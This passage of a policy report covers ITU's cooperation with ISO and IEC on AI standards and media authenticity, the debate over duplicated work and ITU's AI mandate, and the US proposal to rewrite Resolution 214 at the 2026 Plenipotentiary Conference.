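The commitments also do not cover relations between the three bodies, including overlapping standards, the division of subjects and the use of common texts. The Statement does not establish, for example, whether ITU-T or SC 42 should write the next standard on the energy use of AI.

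Supporters valued the Seoul Statement as a sign of agreement. techUK said that if AI standards converge, companies that sell in several countries will be able to comply with the rules more easily. According to Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards*, Vimal Mahendru, a vice-president of IEC, welcomed the link between technical standards and human rights as a decisive step. The article was broadly favourable, but warned that start-ups often have little presence in standards bodies and may be most affected by the standards.

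The most specific criticism concerned existing standards more than the Statement. The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology sector, called the Statement "an important first step" in *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025). It said that some AI standards refer developers to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms. Under such a standard, the same product could protect people well in one country and poorly in another, depending on local law. The organisation wanted the standards bodies to write human rights into technical specifications and help outside groups take part. Both steps would add some of the detail missing from the first three commitments.

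The three bodies do not appear to have held a third summit in 2026 or announced a date for one. In his article on the July 2026 AI for Good meeting, Onoe promotes the database but does not mention a standards summit. The AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* (2026), held in Glasgow in March, has a similar name but belongs to a separate series. If the three bodies held no summit, they have departed from the annual schedule that the UN advisers suggested and lost an obvious occasion to report on the Seoul commitments.

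ITU has continued to publish with ISO and IEC. In late 2026 it was promoting their new joint paper on what international standards can offer for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

### Deepfakes and media authenticity

The three bodies also work together on ways to tell whether a picture, video or recording is genuine. ITU held a workshop on deepfakes and AI watermarking on 31 May 2024. According to ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, the participants decided to set up a permanent group, which ITU convenes under the World Standards Cooperation.

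The group has a clearer division of labour than the database or the summits. An IEC staff member leads its communication work, and an ISO staff member leads its policy work. Touradj Ebrahimi, the convenor of the JPEG committee, and someone from the software company Adobe lead its technical work. Ebrahimi links the group directly to the JPEG committee, which already writes common texts for ITU-T, ISO and IEC.

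In July 2025 the group published two papers. The first, ITU's *Technical paper on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*, surveys existing standards and sorts them into five clusters:

- content provenance, which covers records of where a file came from and how people have edited it
- trust and authenticity
- identifiers for individual pictures, videos and other files
- rights declarations, with which creators can state how others may use their work
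- watermarking, which hides a signal in the content itself

These methods can complement one another. A news photograph might carry a provenance record that names the camera and lists each edit. If someone posts a copy without the record, a watermark in the image could still help identify it. The two methods may come from different standards bodies, so a survey that covers both is useful to a company building a system.

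The survey describes more than 30 standards, projects and guidelines. World Standards Cooperation (2025) lists at least three ITU items: a framework for authenticating multimedia content; a version of H.274, which defines extra information that can travel with coded video; and criteria for evaluating services that check whether a video is authentic. It also lists work by IEEE and a photo metadata standard from IPTC, the news industry's technical body.

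The second paper, *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards* by Buttle and Parokkil, explains to policymakers and regulators how governments can prevent, detect and respond to harmful synthetic media. It includes a matrix of options for what to regulate, whether to use voluntary or mandatory rules, and how much effort to invest. It also has checklists for designing regulations, developing technology and preparing for a crisis, such as a convincing fake video that spreads just before an election. Buttle and Parokkil stress that synthetic media also have legitimate uses, so a blanket ban would do harm.

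The group maps existing work, looks for gaps and gives governments and standards bodies a place to talk. Its objectives do not include writing a standard, and neither paper is one. Any new standard would have to come from a committee such as SG21 or SC 29, under the usual procedures. The survey already included the ITU items when it came out, so it cannot have prompted them.

A year later the group published two more papers, a study of how laws on generative AI are developing in different regions and an updated edition of the technical survey. Its chair, Alessandra Sala, introduced them in *Building trust in AI-generated media*. She described progress towards common policies and compatible technology, but did not name any standard that had resulted from the group's work.

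## The dispute over duplication and ITU's mandate

Governments and outside organisations disagree about how far ITU should go in AI. Some worry that ITU-T will write standards that SC 42, IEEE or the IETF is already working on. Others object to ITU moving from telecommunications into AI policy. These objections often appear together, but either can apply without the other. A standard for mobile networks can be within ITU's mandate and still repeat work by SC 42, while a training course on AI regulation may go beyond what some governments want from ITU without duplicating any standard.

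### What Resolutions 214 and 101 ask for

The Plenipotentiary Conference, ITU's highest decision-making meeting, adopted Resolution 214 on AI in Bucharest in 2022. The resolution applies to all of ITU, which also manages radio spectrum and supports telecommunications in developing countries. Anthony Rutkowski, who runs the firm Netmagic Associates, says governments merged a draft from the United States and Canada with European contributions (*Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a November 2026 opinion piece in CircleID). The North American draft, ITU's *Draft new resolution [CAN/USA-1]* (2022), already had the title that governments adopted, which pairs AI with "telecommunications/ICTs". ICTs are information and communication technologies, a term broad enough to include most computing.

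ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), which governments adopted at the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly in New Delhi, requires ITU-T's study groups to keep applying AI to telecommunications and ICTs in their Recommendations, guidelines and assessment procedures. The subjects listed include network operation, energy, reliability, security and the Internet of Things. They must also review their AI Recommendations periodically as the technology changes.

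Resolution 101 gives the job of coordinating with other bodies mainly to the director of ITU-T's secretariat, who is to look for opportunities to cooperate "as appropriate". It acknowledges that many other organisations write AI standards and recalls ITU-T's experience of working with ISO and IEC. However, it does not mention duplication or require a study group to check whether another body has already covered a subject.

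### Who wanted the narrower scope

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, compared the assembly's proposals and outcomes in *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024). It traced Resolution 101 to three proposals, one from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), one from a regional group of former Soviet states, and one from Australia, Canada and the United States.

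The Asia-Pacific text was almost certainly APT's proposal on ITU-T's standards work, whose title gives the aim as "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". The other title came from ITU's *Draft new resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024), in which Australia, Canada and the United States wrote of AI "in support of" telecommunications. The assembly adopted their title almost word for word. According to the Internet Society, several proposals had suggested a broad scope for AI standards, but the final text covers only the use of AI to support telecommunications and ICTs.

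Both titles mention telecommunications, but they differ mostly in the purpose of the work. Software that predicts which phone mast will fail is AI in support of telecommunications, while a test of whether an operator's customer service chatbot gives dangerous advice is closer to AI safety in telecommunications. Under the Asia-Pacific wording, ITU-T would have had a clearer basis for writing safety standards of this kind.

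Australia, Canada and the United States did not get everything they wanted. Their draft would have limited study groups to their "mandates and core competencies", but the adopted text refers only to mandates. The assembly also removed their mention of JTC 1 as an example of another body working on AI, although it mentioned ISO and IEC elsewhere. The introductory clauses still mention trustworthiness. These clauses assign no tasks, but the Internet Society points out that delegates can cite them later to justify new work.

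Resolution 101 also does not ban other AI work, and members largely decide what a study group does by submitting proposals. By March 2026 SG21 had a new standard on embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or other physical machine), and ITU had set up a temporary group to explore the subject. A robot that depends on a network arguably counts as an ICT application, in which case the limit in the resolution's title excludes very little.

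Some governments also wanted closer political oversight. In June 2024, several countries submitted the *Proposal to establish a Working Group on Artificial Intelligence under Council* (2024) to the ITU Council, which governs the organisation between conferences. Four months later, in Resolution 101, governments referred members who wanted to monitor ITU's AI work to an existing Council group on the information society and development goals, which suggests that the Council had not created a dedicated AI group by then.

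### What the critics want

The Internet Society currently supports ITU studies on AI and quantum technologies if they stay within ITU's technical remit and ITU coordinates them with work elsewhere. It set out this position in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026*, published in August 2026.

More broadly, the Internet Society says ITU has expanded its work on ICTs and the internet since its 1998 Plenipotentiary Conference, although ITU's constitution defines its field. The Internet Society wants internet protocols to stay with the IETF and similar bodies, where anyone can take part without paying a membership fee. It is not neutral, since it helps fund the IETF, but its point about access is fair because only governments vote at a Plenipotentiary Conference, which the Internet Society attends as an observer.

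EU ministers approved a similar line in June 2026. The Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) calls for an ITU that focuses on its mandate and avoids duplicating other organisations. This call concerns ITU as a whole and is linked to the United Nations' current reform programme. The paragraph on AI is more favourable and supports ITU's work with other UN agencies on beneficial uses of AI, within its mandate, such as the AI for Good meetings. It does not claim that ITU-T duplicates other bodies' AI standards.

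The EU's position on funding may limit ITU's AI work more than the EU's general warning about duplication. EU ministers wanted no nominal growth in the unit that determines what each member state pays, while ITU's secretariat had asked for more money for AI. In 2025 the secretariat reviewed more than 100 AI activities to decide which to expand, keep or end. The criteria ITU names include strategic priority, risk and funding, but not overlap with other standards bodies.

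American businesses have also resisted a larger role for ITU, at least on the internet. After the 2022 conference, USCIB, a US business association, said it had opposed any changes to a resolution on internet networks because it considered the existing text flexible enough, and that it was pleased US negotiators had held off more ambitious changes. That resolution is also numbered 101 but is unrelated to the 2024 AI resolution. The same companies might well take a similar view of AI, but their position on the internet is only indirect evidence of this.

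### The case for ITU-T's work

One argument for ITU-T is that developing countries are already members, whereas a country that wants to vote in SC 42 has to join the committee and find experts to follow its work. However, many of SC 42's participants come from developing countries.

A seat is also of little use without people who can read and criticise a draft. ITU provides some training for this. It says a project funded by Japan trained 253 people from 16 countries in AI technology and standards in 2025, through workshops in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia.

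ITU-T's knowledge of telecommunications is a stronger argument. SG12 works on machine learning models that predict the quality of a call or connection, and SG13 works on using AI to spread traffic across a network. A committee of general AI experts would struggle to judge whether a test for such a model resembled real network conditions. The argument is weaker for subjects like robots or the environmental footprint of AI, where ITU-T's experts have a smaller advantage.

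Free access to ITU-T's Recommendations also matters to small companies and universities in poor countries. But a common text offers the same benefit, so free access is no reason to write separate standards.

Competition between standards bodies can be useful. If one committee is slow or chooses a poor method, another can offer an alternative. Separate work can also be faster, as with JTC 21's quality management standard. Competition works best when each user can choose independently, as with guidance on managing a project, and works badly when two systems have to work together, as with image formats.

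### A test case: AI agents

AI agents are a good test case for the charge of duplication. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for someone, such as ordering spare parts from a supplier's website. The supplier needs to know which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent represents and how much the agent may spend. Several standards bodies have reason to work on these questions.

SG17, ITU-T's security study group, is developing standards on security threats, trust frameworks and identity management for AI agents, according to ITU. SG13 is working on how agents communicate and collaborate in future networks. These projects could overlap with SC 42's general work on AI, the work of JTC 1's security subcommittee and the IETF's internet protocols. How much any overlap matters depends on each document's purpose.

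Duplication is least troubling in lists of security threats. If SG17 described attacks on agents in telecommunications networks and SC 42 described attacks on AI systems in general, a security team could read both. The lists would probably overlap, which would waste the experts' time, but they would not stop any products from working together.

Identity is more sensitive because the agent and the website must use the same method. The IETF already maintains OAuth, a protocol that lets people give software, including agents, limited access to an account without handing over their password. A new SG17 protocol for the same job would duplicate OAuth, and websites might have to support both. SG17 could instead complement the IETF's work by explaining how a telecommunications company should use existing protocols to issue and cancel agents' identities.

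The bodies have divided work this way before. SG17 is responsible for X.509, the standard for the digital certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. ISO and IEC publish the same text, and the IETF wrote the rules for using the certificates on the internet. SG17 is also working with JTC 1's security subcommittee on the framework for age checks, so it already has partners for a common text on agents.

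Governments recognised the risk of duplication in identity work at the 2024 assembly. Asia-Pacific countries had proposed a new resolution on digital identities and credentials. The assembly did not approve it, but told SG17 to continue its existing work, study new areas and coordinate with others. According to the Internet Society, the assembly acknowledged that several other bodies were working on the subject and said it hoped coordination would reduce duplicated effort. The Internet Society advised internet organisations to keep watching the work because it overlaps with that of several internet standards groups.

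SG17's work overlaps with that of other bodies in subject matter, but this does not prove that SG17 is duplicating anyone's standard on agents. ITU's March 2026 summary gives only the subjects of SG17's projects. Judging duplication would require checking whether the drafts define new credentials and protocols or build on those that developers already use.

ITU-T also has to avoid duplication among its own study groups. The 2024 assembly told SG13, SG17 and SG20 (Internet of Things and smart cities) to coordinate their work on "trust" and "trustworthiness". Work on agents could easily overlap too, since SG13's rules for communication between agents will need a way to establish which agents to trust, and SG17 is writing trust frameworks.

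### China's role

China led the Asia-Pacific proposal on AI safety and trustworthiness, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. APT lists a lead contact with an email address at China Telecom, a state-owned operator. China also led the region's proposal to change ITU-T's rules of procedure, according to APT (2024), while Japan led the one on the study groups' responsibilities. The assembly kept the rules of procedure unchanged and asked ITU-T's advisory group to discuss possible changes before the next assembly in 2028.

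This shows that China takes an active part in shaping ITU-T's mandate. It could have an incentive to, because states have more power in ITU than in bodies where companies or individual engineers decide. But the AI proposal was regional, and India, which helped with it, has its own interests in ITU. China is also a voting member of JTC 1, so it does not rely on ITU alone for influence. Its record at the 2024 assembly is poor evidence of which body it prefers for AI, since any country that wants to change ITU-T's mandate has to do it there.

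### The Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha

The strongest challenge to ITU's AI work came from the United States, which had helped write both resolutions. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI. He also said the US government would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

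A month later, the United States asked the Plenipotentiary Conference to rewrite Resolution 214. ITU posted the proposal, Addendum 10 in *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), on 25 October, about two weeks before the conference opened. According to the summary of Rutkowski's article in CircleID, the proposal would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics.

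This goes much further than the joint draft of 2024, which aimed to keep ITU-T's AI work close to telecommunications. It also has little to do with duplicate standards. The ban would probably have had the most effect on ITU's work outside ITU-T. For example, ITU and UNESCO coordinate the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet for the first time in July 2026, and ITU trains officials in AI governance.

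Technical standards would have been harder to classify. A method for measuring how well a model predicts network faults has no obvious connection to governance, but a regulator could later make it compulsory. A ban on ethics work would also have been hard to reconcile with ITU's human rights commitments in the Seoul Statement.

The conference received five other proposals on Resolution 214, from African countries, European countries, the Arab states, Australia, and a group made up of China, India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski, who wanted to keep the resolution, described all five as modest.

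The conference closed on 27 November. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions. ITU posted a provisional version that day, but only authorised users could open it, so at the end of November outsiders could not check whether governments had revised Resolution 214 or accepted any part of the US proposal.

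*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists "promoting the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" among the published priorities. This priority includes supporting international AI standards that make ICTs more efficient and resilient, and helping developing countries build their skills. ITU will therefore continue to work on AI standards, and the emphasis on ICTs is close to the scope of Resolution 101. The summary uses "AI" instead of the American term. It does not mention AI governance, regulation or ethics, which would be consistent with the ban the United States wanted, but a short list of priorities could have left them out anyway.
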